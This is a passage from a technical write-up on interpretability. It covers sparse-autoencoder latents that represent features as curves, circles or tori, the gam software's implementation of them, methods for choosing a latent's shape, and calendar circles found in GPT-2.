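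A curve with more harmonics or many spline pieces has more room to stretch. It can keep length 1 everywhere and still run quickly through some positions and slowly through others. If every position moves from $t$ to $t + 0.1\sin 2\pi t$ and the curve changes to match, the gap between Monday and Tuesday grows from 0.143 to 0.221 and the gap between Thursday and Friday shrinks to 0.056. The remedy is to replace $t$ by the share of the curve's total length that lies before it:

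$$\tilde t = \frac{\int_0^t \|\hat g'(s)\|\,ds}{\int_0^1 \|\hat g'(s)\|\,ds}.$$

Equal steps in $\tilde t$ then cover equal distances along the curve. The basis may not be able to express the curve exactly in terms of $\tilde t$, so it can be easier to leave the decoder alone and store the conversion from $t$ to $\tilde t$. gam applies an even-speed conversion between optimisation steps. According to its documentation, this leaves the reconstruction and the smoothness penalty unchanged.

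Even speed can conflict with the term that spreads positions evenly. If 40% of the mentions of twentieth-century years fall in the 1990s, an even spread gives that decade 40% of the interval, although it may cover only about a tenth of the curve's length. The spread term is therefore best kept weak and used mainly to prevent collapse.

#### Comparing two runs

Even speed leaves the starting point and the direction of a circle free, so a second training run may learn $t_B = \pm t_A + c$. Suppose run A has Monday at 0, Tuesday at 0.143 and Wednesday at 0.286, while run B has them at 0.3, 0.157 and 0.014. The runs agree perfectly, because $t_B = 0.3 - t_A$. To find this out, one first matches the latents of the two runs, for example by the tokens on which they are active, and then computes

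$$\Big|\tfrac1n\sum_j e^{2\pi i (t_B - t_A)}\Big| \quad\text{and}\quad \Big|\tfrac1n\sum_j e^{2\pi i (t_B + t_A)}\Big| .$$

The larger value gives the direction, and the angle of its average gives $c$. In the example, the values over all seven days are 0 and 1. For seven random positions, the larger value averages about 0.43, so a comparison needs more than seven labels or a strict cutoff. gam includes a module that compares circle positions across runs in this way, ignoring rotation and reversal.

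When a curve is traced at constant speed over an interval, the position can only be reversed. A torus allows many more changes, such as replacing its positions $t$ and $s$ with $t$ and $s+t$. With one harmonic per circle, the product basis reconstructs a flat torus (two circles in perpendicular planes) equally well from either pair, so two training runs could learn different second positions that are both correct. Requiring movement along one position to be perpendicular to movement along the other rules this out for the flat torus.

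### When distance along the curve has a meaning

Even speed makes positions reflect distances in activation space. Whether these match distances between the feature's values, such as days or years, is a separate matter, and Modell and colleagues prove a result about it. Besides their continuous, one-to-one map $\phi$ from values to unit vectors, they assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity depends only on how far apart the values are:

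$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z') = f\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad f'(0) < 0 .$$

Here $d$ is the distance between values and $f$ is an unknown smooth function. Since a vector's similarity with itself is 1, two nearby unit vectors satisfy

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2f(d^2) \approx -2f'(0)\,d^2 .$$

A short step of size $d$ between values therefore covers a distance of $\sqrt{-2f'(0)}\,d$ between vectors. Adding up the steps of a path gives their theorem that a path's length on the curve is $\sqrt{-2f'(0)}$ times its length in the space of values. The conversion depends on $f$ only through its derivative at 0.

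The distances have to be measured along the curve. In the week with a second harmonic of weight 0.5, rescaled to length 1, neighbouring days are 1.14 apart along the curve and days three apart are 3.41 apart, exactly three times as far. In a straight line, the distances are 1.04 and 1.79, less than twice as far. The theorem also holds for curves that ring, because it uses only the similarity between close neighbours, so a rebound further away has no effect.

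For a single curve, one can always define the distance between two values as the length of curve between them, so the theorem is informative only if someone chooses a distance in advance and the similarities between vectors follow it. If the vectors for 1 and 2 are less similar than those for 91 and 92, ordinary differences between numbers fail the assumption, but differences between their logarithms might satisfy it. The theorem does not apply to a feature with only seven separate values, such as the day of the week, because there is no continuous path between them. The path would have to come from mentions of times between the days.

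Modell and colleagues tested whether a curve in GPT-2 small keeps the years 1900 to 1999 in order. They isolated the years with an ordinary SAE, linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours, and ranked the points by their distance through this network from the average for 1900. The rank correlation with the true year was 0.97 by Kendall's measure and over 0.99 by Spearman's. This is strong evidence of the order, but the correlation would be just as high if some decades took up far more of the curve than others. They also compared similarities and distances along the curve with assumed distances for colours, years and dates, which bears more directly on the theorem. None of these tests used a coordinate latent.

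### Failures particular to this design

#### The position freezes

A coordinate latent can turn into a flat one during training. If $u_1$ and $v_1$ start near zero, the curve is almost the constant $c$, and moving $t$ barely changes the output. The encoder then gets almost no gradient from the error for adjusting the position. The average gradient for $u_1$ and $v_1$ is also zero as long as positions are unrelated to the remaining error. Training can stay near this point for a long time, and the smoothness penalty makes this worse because a constant curve has no bending to penalize.

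A large offset weakens the training pressure to learn a curve. For a circle of radius 1 whose centre is at a perpendicular distance of 2 from the origin, a flat latent along the offset already captures 80% of the squared length. These are calculations, and how often latents in sparse dictionaries fail to learn the curve seems to be unknown. The closest observation comes from van Hulst and colleagues, whose autoencoder for the Möbius strip often stopped using one of its two positions.

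An $R_k$ near 1 indicates a frozen position, but a latent with random positions and a constant curve is just as flat and has an $R_k$ near 0. Measuring how much the latent's output varies with $t$ is a better check. Two precautions against flat latents are to start $u_1$ and $v_1$ along the two main directions of variation among the tokens on which the latent is active, and to begin with a low smoothness penalty.

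#### One curve threads unrelated concepts

The opposite failure is a curve that fits too much. A three-harmonic curve can pass through any seven points, so one latent can replace seven flat latents for concepts that never occur together. In a dictionary with a fixed number of units, this frees six for other features, though it saves no decoder parameters, because the curve's seven basis functions use as many as seven flat latents.

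The smoothness penalty is the obvious defence, but it is weaker than it looks. The table gives the bending integral of several curves divided by their variance, relative to a plain circle:

| Curve | Relative bending |
|---|---|
| Plain circle | 1 |
| Week with a second harmonic of weight 0.5 | 4 |
| Curve orientation in InceptionV1, four harmonics | 33 |
| Seven unrelated concepts in perpendicular directions | 33 |

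The third row uses the shares of variance that Fel and colleagues measured in their subspace latent, and the other rows are calculated. In the third row, the fourth harmonic holds only 7% of the variance but contributes more than half of the bending. A penalty strong enough to prevent threading would therefore also flatten a feature whose ripples seem to be real.

A better check is to look at the tokens. If the positions form tight clusters with unrelated meanings and nothing between them, the curve is probably an accident of the fit. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) has an example from a different design, the quadratic latents described earlier. Its appendix shows the first four latents of a dictionary, without selection, and one of them combines two separate concepts, with one side active on words such as "world" and "global" and the other on words such as "believe"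 and "think". The manifolds at the front of the paper took about an hour of filtering to find, so a few attractive curves are weak evidence about the rest of a dictionary.

#### Flat latents take the curve first

In a dictionary with both kinds of latent, the flat ones may tile a feature before any coordinate latent has learned the feature's shape. A flat latent only has to learn one direction, while a coordinate latent has to learn its curve and its positions together.

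Once several latents have tiled a curve, replacing them with a coordinate latent barely lowers the training loss. With one latent active per token, seven tiles reconstruct seven fixed weekday vectors exactly, and 24 tiles miss only 0.6% of the variance of a full circle. The main benefit of switching is that it frees places in the dictionary, but this doesn't affect the gradient until another feature uses them. A tiled dictionary can have low error and sensible labels even though each latent covers only one part of the curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares flat latents to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant.

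Training the coordinate latents first, then adding flat latents to reconstruct what remains, would keep the two kinds from competing to explain the same activations. Without that competition, though, the curves might pass through unrelated concepts.

Curves may also capture real but uninteresting features, such as a token's place in the text. gam has a step that removes such known curves from the activation vectors before it fits the dictionary.

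### gam as a worked implementation

gam is the most complete public implementation of coordinate latents covered here. Everything in this account comes from the developer's own code and documentation, which no independent reviewer appears to have checked. According to gam's README, Claude wrote most of that file, with some human feedback. The software also changes quickly. The developer released 29 versions of the SAE component of gam (2026) between 27 June and 6 September. The latest of these is 0.3.155, while the details of the solver below come from the older 0.3.65.

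#### Gates and temperature

gam 0.3.65 has no trained encoder. For every input, it stores one adjustable score $\ell_k$ and one position for each latent, and fits all of them together with the matrices $B_k$. A gate turns the scores into the weights $a_k$, and the user can choose among three:

- Softmax sets $a_k = e^{\ell_k/\tau}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}$, so the weights of one input add up to 1.
- A gate based on the Indian buffet process, a probability model for sets of active features, gives each latent its own on-off weight.
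- A JumpReLU gate gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and sets it to exactly zero if its score is below a threshold.

The number $\tau$ is a temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.993, 0.007 and nearly 0 at $\tau = 0.2$. The fit can start with a high $\tau$, so that every latent is partly active, and lower it until the choice is almost all-or-nothing. gam offers three schedules for this: multiplying $\tau$ by a fixed rate, lowering it in equal steps, and dividing the starting value by $1+i$ at step $i$. Each stops at a minimum. Going from $\tau = 1$ to a minimum of 0.1 takes 9 steps with the third schedule and 22 with the first at a rate of 0.9.

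The softmax gate is a poor fit for language models because an activation vector is a sum of many features, while the gate assigns each input to a single latent as $\tau$ approaches zero. Even at higher temperatures, it cannot give two features their full weight at once. All three gates also limit how far the strength can vary, because a latent's largest possible contribution is the curve itself. If the dictionary has only one latent, the code fixes its weight at 1, so its strength cannot vary. Version 0.3.155 addresses this with a Top-K gate and an encoder that returns the active latents and gives an amplitude and a position for each.

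#### Penalties

The loss in 0.3.65 has four parts: half the squared reconstruction error, a sparsity term that depends on the gate, the smoothness penalty, and a term for the positions,

$$\sum_k\Big(\tfrac12\,\alpha_k \sum_i t_{ik}^2 - \tfrac{n}{2}\log\alpha_k\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. This last term differs from the spread term $R_k^2$ above. It is a bell-shaped prior centred on position 0, and its purpose is to switch off positions that a latent does not need. If $\alpha_k$ takes its best value for given positions, squeezing all of them to a tenth of their size lowers the term by 2.3 per input. Taken alone, it therefore rewards the collapse that the spread term is meant to prevent.

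gam selects the penalty weights by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which prefers the weights that make the data most probable after averaging over possible curves. The additional parts of that criterion can offset the reward for squeezing. REML treats whatever a curve does not explain as random noise, however, and in a language model much of it consists of other features.

The prior is also awkward on a circle because the code squares the position. Positions 0.01 and 0.99 are neighbours, but their squares are 0.0001 and 0.98, so the penalty jumps where the position wraps from 1 to 0.

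#### The joint solver

A dictionary of 100 circle latents has 200 unknowns per input, a score and a position for each latent. With 10,000 inputs that makes 2 million, and the matrices $B_k$ add another 2.9 million if each has seven basis functions in 4,096 dimensions. gam updates all of them together, using the fact that two inputs affect each other only through the shared matrices:

1. It approximates the loss around the current values by a quadratic function.
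2. It solves for each input's own unknowns in terms of the changes to the matrices, which removes them from the problem.
3. It solves the smaller remaining system for the matrices.
4. It substitutes the answer back to get the changes for each input.
5. It tries the full step and halves it, up to 12 times, until the loss falls by enough.

Step 3 needs a table with one row and one column for every basis function in the dictionary. On an ordinary computer, the code limits this table to 2 GiB, enough for 16,384 functions or about 2,340 circle latents with seven functions each. Beyond that, it can ignore latents with tiny weights, except in softmax dictionaries that contain circles. The full table for 32,000 circle latents would need about 400 GB, so the code has to process the inputs in batches.

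Version 0.3.155 of gam has two fitting routes. If the dictionary has no more latents than the activation vector has dimensions, gam fits everything densely, with uncertainty bands around the curves. Larger dictionaries use Top-K gates, and the solver finds each token's active latents while holding the dictionary fixed. The README's example uses 32,000 latents with eight active per token. According to the README, gam returns a fit only if the optimisation has converged and passed a check. A separate module trains a fast encoder to imitate the solver, like the combination of fast encoder and solver described in the previous section.

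The README reports no fits to a language model's activations. Its pictures show gam's ordinary curve and surface fitting recovering six shapes, including a knot, a torus and a Möbius strip, from noisy points in three dimensions. The code includes measures for SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the README gives no scores. A useful first result would compare the reconstruction error on a real model with that of an SAE that uses as many numbers per token.

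## What a fixed shape assumes, and how the shape is chosen

The designer of a coordinate latent picks its shape before training. Training can bend and stretch the decoder curve, but it cannot cut a circle open or join the two ends of an interval, because the basis functions and the rule for wrapping positions fix the shape. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of shapes inside a trained dictionary of coordinate latents. The available evidence on how to choose a shape comes from calculations, labelled activation vectors and ordinary SAEs.

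### What each shape commits the latent to

| Shape | Positions | Assumption about the feature's values | Example that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | one, which wraps | no first or last value, so every value has neighbours on both sides | months |
| Interval | one, with limits | a first and a last value, which need not be similar | a person's age |
| Torus | two, which both wrap | two cyclic values that occur in every combination | weekday and hour of an appointment |
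| Sphere | two, of which one wraps | two values, one of which loses its meaning at either end of the other | a place on the globe |

Van Hulst and colleagues state that learned positions can match the true values only if a continuous one-to-one map, with a continuous inverse, exists between the space of positions and the space of values. This requirement does not depend on distances, so a horseshoe counts as an interval even if its ends nearly touch.

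Even when the shape is right, a small error can cause a large change in the position coordinates, as happens near the poles of a sphere. The gam 0.2.3 source on docs.rs builds a sphere from an interval for latitude and a circle for longitude, so longitude has no effect at the poles. At latitude 80°, a sideways error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 changes the longitude by 33°, compared with 5.7° at the equator.

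All of these shapes also assume that the feature is continuous. The decoder returns a vector for every position, including those between Tuesday and Wednesday, whether or not the network ever produces one. If nothing lies between the observed values, a few separate flat latents describe the feature as well as a curve does. A flexible curve can pass through any seven points, so a good fit to the days of the week doesn't show whether the feature is continuous.

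### Circular values on an interval latent

Suppose an encoder assigns each point of a circle a position on an interval, and assigns nearby points nearby positions. Then some pair of opposite points must share a position. To prove this, write the encoder as a continuous function $f(s)$ of the true position $s$, where $s=0$ and $s=1$ are the same point, and compare opposite points:

$$h(s) = f(s) - f(s+\tfrac12).$$

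Half a turn later,

$$h(s+\tfrac12) = f(s+\tfrac12) - f(s+1) = -h(s).$$

If $h(0)=0$, the points at $0$ and $\tfrac12$ share a position. Otherwise $h$ has opposite signs at $0$ and $\tfrac12$. Since $h$ is continuous, it is zero somewhere in between, and there $f(s)=f(s+\tfrac12)$.

Varying the strength does not help on a circle centred on the origin, because the two opposite points are $x$ and $-x$, and a latent that gives both the same position can only produce vectors on one ray. If the radius is 1, it can at best reconstruct one point exactly and output zero for the other, so the pair's total squared error is at least 1.

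The damage can still be small. An encoder's output could rise steadily from 0 to 1 over 95% of the circle and fall back over the other 5%, so that only tokens in that 5% would be affected. A feature with discrete values, such as the day of the week, may lose nothing, because the fall can happen in the gap between Sunday and Monday, where there are no tokens.

The proof also assumes a continuous encoder. A solver that searches for the best position for each input can give nearby inputs very different positions. With an open spline whose ends meet, it can reconstruct a full circle exactly, but the positions are misleading. On a 24-hour clock, 23:59 would be at 0.999 and 00:01 at 0.001, and averaging them would give noon.

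### Ordered values on a circle latent

The opposite mistake is harder to notice because a circle latent can fit ordered values very well. If a straight segment takes up the whole circle, three harmonics miss 17% of its variance. If it takes up 80%, the decoder can use the remaining arc to return to the segment's start, and three harmonics miss only 0.5%. These are least-squares calculations for an ideal segment.

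Say the feature is the year, with 1900 at position 0 and 2000 at position 0.8. Two errors follow:

- **The ends become neighbours.** The short way round from 1990 to 1910 covers 0.36 of the circle, which is also the distance from 1910 to 1955.
- **The unused arc decodes to something.** In this fit, position 0.9 gives exactly the vector for 1950. Someone who moves the position steadily past 2000 would see the years run backwards, quickly, to 1900.

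An unused arc is therefore worth looking for. The example code in *gam 0.3.147* reports the smallest and largest position that a latent uses. These show the range in use on an interval, but they can miss a gap on a circle. If the positions in use run from 0.7 up to 1, which is the same point as 0, and on to 0.3, the smallest is near 0 and the largest near 1, although 40% of the circle is empty. A safer method is to sort the positions and find the largest gap, including the one between the last position and the first. An unused arc does not prove that the feature is an interval, because the data may lack the values that belong there.

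### One-dimensional data on a torus latent

A torus latent fitted to a feature with a single cyclic value has one more position than it needs. The tokens then lie along a closed path on the torus. If the path is the diagonal $s=t$ on a 20 by 20 grid, the data occupy 20 cells and leave the other 380 empty. In the empty cells, the basis and the smoothness penalty alone determine the decoder's output.

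The problem will not show up in reconstruction error, because extra positions also make a latent more flexible along the path. With three harmonics per circle, the product basis on the diagonal contains harmonics up to the sixth, which gives 13 functions instead of the circle latent's seven. On a path where the second position goes round seven times as fast as the first, the basis contains harmonics up to the 24th, so the latent could pass through any 49 points. A torus latent can therefore reconstruct data from a rippled circle better than a circle latent can, even when the data varies in only one way.

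The failure also occurs with two real values if they don't vary freely. A latent for the month and the outdoor temperature would be trained on few tokens that combine January with heat, so its decoder would be unreliable for that combination.

### Choosing from known labels

The simplest way to choose a shape is by hand. The example in *gam 0.3.147* specifies 16 latents, each a circle with one position. This is reasonable if the designer has collected tokens for a known feature, such as the month, and wants to study it. But in a dictionary of thousands of latents, nobody knows beforehand which latent will learn which feature. The network may also represent a feature in a different shape from the one its label suggests.

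Labels can also test the shape before anyone trains a latent. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, proposed a method that works as follows:

1. Give every token a label $y$ between 0 and 1, such as the day of the year.
2. Choose a candidate shape and write down the distance $D_{ij}$ that it implies between any two labels. With $\Delta = |y_i-y_j|$, a line has $D=\Delta$, a semicircle $D=2\sin(\pi\Delta/2)$ and a circle $D=2\sin(\pi\min(\Delta,1-\Delta))$.
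3. Find points whose distances match $D_{ij}$ as closely as possible. This step is classical multidimensional scaling.
4. Fit a linear map $W$, by regression with a small penalty, from the activation vectors to those points.
5. On tokens that the fit did not use, compute the stress

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\| - D_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} D_{ij}^2}.$$

6. Repeat for every candidate and keep the one with the least stress.

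Their seven candidates were a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equally distant clusters. The semicircle counts as an interval here because it has two ends.

Numbering the weekdays 0 to 6 and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 in the first step puts Monday and Sunday at the same point on the circle. One of the two circles that Tiblias and colleagues used avoids this by dividing each label by one more than the largest label, which for weekdays is 7.

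#### What the tests found

Tiblias and colleagues wrote short prompts about three people and a time, such as one asking who took a bus first, and sampled the dates, hours and durations evenly. They used instruction-tuned models of 2 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the untuned versions of three of these models. All scores are $-\log S$, so higher is better. The table gives averages over 500 resampled datasets for two of the eight tasks: dates within a year and events of the twentieth century.

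| Model | Dates: line | Dates: semicircle | Dates: circle | Events: line | Events: semicircle | Events: circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.04 | 2.21 | 1.91 | 2.07 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.27 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 1.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 2.74 | 2.86 | 1.72 | 1.89 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.01 | 2.38 | 2.61 | 1.65 | 1.87 | 1.62 |

In all four models, a circle fit dates best and a semicircle fit events best. A logarithmic line fit durations and how often something happens best in these models, though Tiblias and colleagues caution that their labels were themselves spaced logarithmically. The dates covered all 365 days, including the turn of the year, where a circle and an interval differ most. The circle's better fit is therefore good evidence that the models place late December near early January in these prompts.

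In ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times, however, the best shape usually scored about as well as those ranked second to fourth. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times to break the ties. This shows that the ranking is stable on these tokens, but it adds no new tokens, and with 500 repetitions even a very small difference can pass a significance test.

Scores are also hard to compare between shapes because their baselines differ. As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels, which destroys any real structure. The winning shape's score fell in every task, but circles still scored between 0.81 and 1.00, compared with 0.48 to 0.74 for semicircles and 0.24 to 0.52 for logarithmic lines. This is probably because distances between points on a circle vary less, relative to their size, than distances on a line. A projection that placed all tokens equally far apart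 would contain no information, yet with natural logarithms it would score 1.66 as a circle, 1.27 as a semicircle and 1.10 as a line.

The circle's advantage over the semicircle on dates, between 0.07 and 0.23 across seven models, is therefore no larger than the difference between the floors. Floors matter less when the fit is good, so this doesn't overturn the result. But it does weaken the finding that the circle also fits the time of day best. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored about 1.21 on the time of day, and 0.99 with shuffled labels. In Qwen, the gain over shuffled labels was only 0.07. A fairer test would score every candidate on shuffled labels and compare the gains.

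Two or three clusters are too few to choose a shape, which limits what one can conclude for a dictionary. On a task with only two classes, warm and cold months, six of the seven shapes reached identical scores, since any two points fit almost any shape. The seventh, the ordinary circle, scored zero, presumably because labels 0 and 1 are the same point on it.

The shape also depended on the question. With the same three dates in the prompt, the last token's activation vectors formed a circle when the question was who came first, and clusters when the question was who did something in spring. A dictionary trains on all tokens together, so the training data for a single date latent could include both arrangements.

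Tiblias and colleagues also added random noise to the subspace their method found, at the date token, and the models' accuracy fell as the noise grew. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect, so the models use the method's subspace. This result gives little evidence about which curve lies in that subspace, because noise would disrupt a circle and a semicircle equally.

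### Training several shapes and comparing them

Without labels, the designer can fit the same tokens with several shapes and compare the results. Training error alone would favour the shape with the most functions. Two common corrections are to measure the error on tokens that the fit did not use, and to compute the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the curves that a shape allows. *model comparison*, a guide to a statistics package, describes the marginal likelihood as a number that increases with a better fit and decreases with wasted flexibility.

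gam offers the second route. Its *topology selector* source file lists five candidates: a flat patch, a circle, a sphere, a torus and a cylinder. An interval has no entry of its own, and a one-dimensional flat patch is the closest equivalent. Another file, *reml compare*, ranks fitted models by the gap in log evidence from the winner. It turns each gap into a Bayes factor, which says how many times more probable the data are under one model than under the other.

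A rough version of the calculation fits on paper. With $k$ decoder numbers, $n$ tokens and known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log evidence is approximately

$$\frac{\text{squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{k}{2}\ln n .$$

The figures below are invented. A feature lies in a known six-dimensional subspace, 500 tokens activate the latent, and the noise variance is 1. Both shapes use one strength and one position per token, so the contributions of these parameters roughly cancel when the shapes are compared.

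| Invented comparison | Circle, 3 harmonics | Interval, 7 spline pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2,050 | 2,010 |
| Decoder numbers | 7 × 6 = 42 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Half the squared error | 1,025 | 1,005 |
| Complexity charge | 130.5 | 186.4 |
| Total (lower is better) | 1,155.5 | 1,191.4 |

The interval fits better, but the Bayes factor favors the circle by about $4\times10^{15}$ (a natural log of 35.9). This figure is unreliable because it assumes that the noise is independent from token to token, while interference from other features may recur in the same way every time.

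The result also depends on the number of tokens. If the interval's advantage in squared error stays at 0.08 per token, it gains $0.04\,n$ on the first term and loses $9\ln n$ on the second. The two are equal at about 1,670 tokens, and with 4,000 tokens the interval would win by 85. The same feature could therefore be assigned a circle in a small sample and an interval in a large one. If the true curve is a circle that three harmonics describe slightly inaccurately, the larger sample leads to the wrong choice.

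Held-out error avoids the assumption about noise, but a random split is a weak test when the feature has only twelve values. The held-out tokens fall into the same twelve clusters as the training tokens, so a curve can score well even if its path between the clusters makes no sense. A better test is to fit the curve without any tokens of one value, then measure how well it predicts those tokens.

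Leaving out one value and predicting it from the others can help distinguish a circle from an interval. If the months lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and December is left out, the midpoint between November and January misses it by 0.13. An interval ends at December, so it cannot use January. It misses by 0.27 if it continues in a straight line from October and November, and by 0.52 if it stops at November. For twelve evenly spaced values on a straight line, the interval predicts better. Continuing the line gives the last value exactly, while the midpoint between the eleventh and first values falls near the middle of the line. This test needs labels, or at least clusters that can be put in order, and it is most informative at the ends.

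### A family that runs from circle to interval

One can add a parameter for how closed the curve is and estimate it with the others, instead of choosing between two shapes. *Crate gam_geometry*, the documentation of gam's geometry package, lists a continuous family between circle and interval, with a "boundary conductance" and a confidence interval for the closure.

A simple construction with these ingredients starts from an open curve and adds a penalty $\tfrac12\kappa\,\|g(0)-g(1)\|^2$ on the gap between its ends. With $\kappa=0$ the ends are free and the curve is an interval. As $\kappa$ grows, the ends come together. If the data alone would put the ends a distance $G$ apart, and each end is held in place with weight $w$, the fitted gap is

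$$\frac{G}{1+2\kappa/w}.$$

At $\kappa = w/2$ the gap is half as wide as the data suggest. A smooth circle also needs the two slopes to match, which takes a second penalty of the same kind.

To get a confidence interval for $\kappa$, one fixes $\kappa$ at each value on a grid, refits everything else, and records the log-likelihood. The values of $\kappa$ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best form a 95% interval. The usual theory behind 1.92 fails at $\kappa=0$ and at infinite $\kappa$, the two shapes in question, so the interval is only approximate there.

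This approach can leave the choice of shape undecided, whereas directly comparing two fits would still pick one. If few tokens lie near the two ends, then $w$ is small, almost any $\kappa$ fits equally well, and the range of plausible values extends from one shape to the other. The approach is useful only with enough tokens near the seam, and it starts from a guess about where the seam is. The estimate of $\kappa$ measures how near the ends are, not whether the network treats them as neighbours, because a curve whose ends are close but distinct is still an interval, however large $\kappa$ is.

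### Persistent homology

Persistent homology looks for loops in a cloud of points without fitting any curve, and it needs no labels. The procedure is:

1. Start with separate points and a distance $r=0$.
2. Increase $r$. Connect two points when they are within $r$ of each other, and fill in a triangle when all three of its sides are present.
3. Record the $r$ at which a closed loop of connections first appears, and the $r$ at which triangles fill it in.
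4. Treat loops that last over a long range of $r$ as real and short-lived ones as noise.

*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* gives an example with 20 points from a unit circle, in which one loop appears at $r=0.85$ and disappears at 1.79. For very many points on a perfect circle, the loop would appear near 0 and disappear at $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

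Seven evenly spaced points also form a loop, which appears at a distance of 0.87 and disappears at 1.95. If all seven are equally far from one another, all the connections appear at once and no loop forms. The method can therefore distinguish an ordered ring from a set of unrelated concepts, which a three-harmonic decoder cannot do. However, ripples in the curve weaken the signal even when the days are still in order. With a second harmonic of weight 0.5, the idealised week has a loop from 1.17 to 2.00, so the ratio of end to start falls from 2.2 to 1.7.

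The same article applied the method to GPT-2 to automate the search that Engels and colleagues had done by eye. It grouped the latents of a ready-made SAE by how similar their decoder directions were, and found which of one million sampled tokens activated each group. For each group, it then rebuilt the activation vectors from that group's latents alone, reduced them to 20 dimensions and scored the most prominent loop.

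Reducing the data to 20 dimensions makes the loop last over a wider range of distances. If every coordinate has noise of 0.1, two noisy copies of the same point in 768 dimensions are typically 3.9 apart, and two opposite points on a unit circle are 4.4 apart, so the loop would last only from about 3.9 to 4.3. In 20 dimensions, it lasts from about 0.6 to 1.8.

The search did not find weekdays or months. Several groups had p-values below 0.05, but the article calculates these from the groups' own scores, so about one group in twenty will fall below 0.05 even if none contains a ring. Group 426, which passed on both measures, responded to tokens at the start of texts, many of them the letter E. Three others had the best possible p-value on a measure that compares the end of a loop with its start, but scored 0.0000 on the measure that takes size into account. The first measure ignores size, so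 a tiny loop among a few near-identical tokens can score as well as a large one.

The article attributes the result to the small sample and the SAE, which is a fair guess, since Engels and colleagues trained their own. It also notes that the approach misses features without loops, such as intervals, and that its scores test for one dominant loop, whereas a torus has two.

### Dictionaries whose latents compete

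The last method, which *gam 0.3.154* describes as its default, starts with a mixture of shapes in one dictionary and lets training select among them. The mixture can include lines, open curves, circles, spheres, tori, graphs and flat patches. Latents compete for tokens, and a separate smoothing weight and position prior can flatten a latent's curve or shrink its range. Some latents keep their shape, some collapse to a point and become flat latents, and some die. The software rejects a dictionary made only of circles if it has more latents than the activation vector has dimensions, because "most features are not cyclic". That is plausible, though nobody knows what share of a language model's features is cyclic.

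This is the only one of the five methods that suits a large dictionary of unknown features. It needs enough latents of each shape at the start, a rule that penalizes richer shapes for their extra freedom, and tokens that cover each feature well.

Noise activates latents with richer shapes more often: a circle latent activates on noise more often than a flat latent with the same threshold. A shared threshold would therefore assign circle latents some tokens that belong to no feature. A Top-K rule that compares lengths across shapes has the same bias.

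A feature might also stay with the first latent that learns it, as happened with subspace latents of mixed sizes. For example, a year feature could stay with a circular latent that happened to start nearby. Since a circle with an unused arc fits ordered values almost perfectly, moving the feature to an interval latent later would barely reduce the reconstruction error.

A count of the surviving shapes is therefore weak evidence about the network. One check is to retrain with a different starting mixture, say 10% circles instead of 50%, and see whether the same tokens still end up on a circle.

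### How gaps and frequencies reverse the choice

All of these methods depend on which values occur in the text and how often. A change in either can change the result, even if the network's own curve stays the same.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a circle of radius 1, but the sample contains only times from 07:00 to 22:00. The missing nine hours leave a 135° gap, so the data form a curve whose ends are 1.85 apart. An interval latent reconstructs this curve without error. Persistent homology also finds no loop, because triangles fill the circle at a distance of 1.73, before the ends connect. In general, it misses the loop when the gap exceeds 120°.

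A single mention of 02:30 in the sample can change this result, because it splits the gap into two of 67.5° and a loop appears from 1.11 to 1.73. If 0.5% of all times in the corpus fall in the missing nine hours, a sample of 200 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none of them, so whether a loop appears varies from sample to sample.

An interval can also be mistaken for a circle. A horseshoe that covers 300° of a unit circle is an interval, but its ends are only 1 apart. Persistent homology detects a loop that lasts from scale 1 to 1.73, and a circle latent fits the curve well, leaving a 60° arc unused. So a method can confuse the two shapes in either direction, depending only on how much of the curve the data cover and how far it bends.

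Unequal frequencies have a similar effect even without a gap. Suppose that 45% of the tokens mention noon, 45% mention midnight, and the other 10% are spread evenly around the clock. A straight interval from noon to midnight then accounts for 95% of the variance. If all times were equally common, it would account for 50%. A criterion that allows a loss of 10% of the variance for a simpler curve would select the straight interval in the first case and the circle in the second.

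Supervised multidimensional scaling is vulnerable to this too, because it adds up errors over pairs of tokens. The most useful pairs for distinguishing a circle from an interval have one token near each end. If the first and last tenth of the range each hold 10% of the tokens, these make up 2% of all pairs. If each holds 1%, the share falls to 0.02%. Tiblias and colleagues sampled their labels evenly, so their scores don't show how the method performs at the label frequencies of ordinary text.

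Where labels exist, weighting each value equally removes the effect of frequency. Without labels, the designer can divide the learned positions into equal stretches and give each stretch the same total weight, but those positions already depend on the shape being tested. Neither method supplies values missing from the data. The designer has to write prompts about those values, such as trains that leave at three in the morning, and see where the network represents them.

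## Days of the week and months of the year

Weekdays and months are the usual test case for curved features because their order is well known and cyclic. No published experiment appears to have trained a coordinate latent on them. The evidence comes from flat latents, flat latents trained in pairs, and the activation vectors themselves.

### Circles in clusters of flat latents

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found calendar circles with SAEs whose latents were all flat. Latents that tile one curve tend to point in similar directions, so grouping latents by direction should bring the whole curve together. For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they took a ready-made SAE with about 25,000 latents and sorted the latents into 1,000 clusters. They then treated each cluster as follows:

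1. Keep only the tokens on which at least one latent in the cluster is active.
2. Rebuild each activation vector from that cluster's latents alone.
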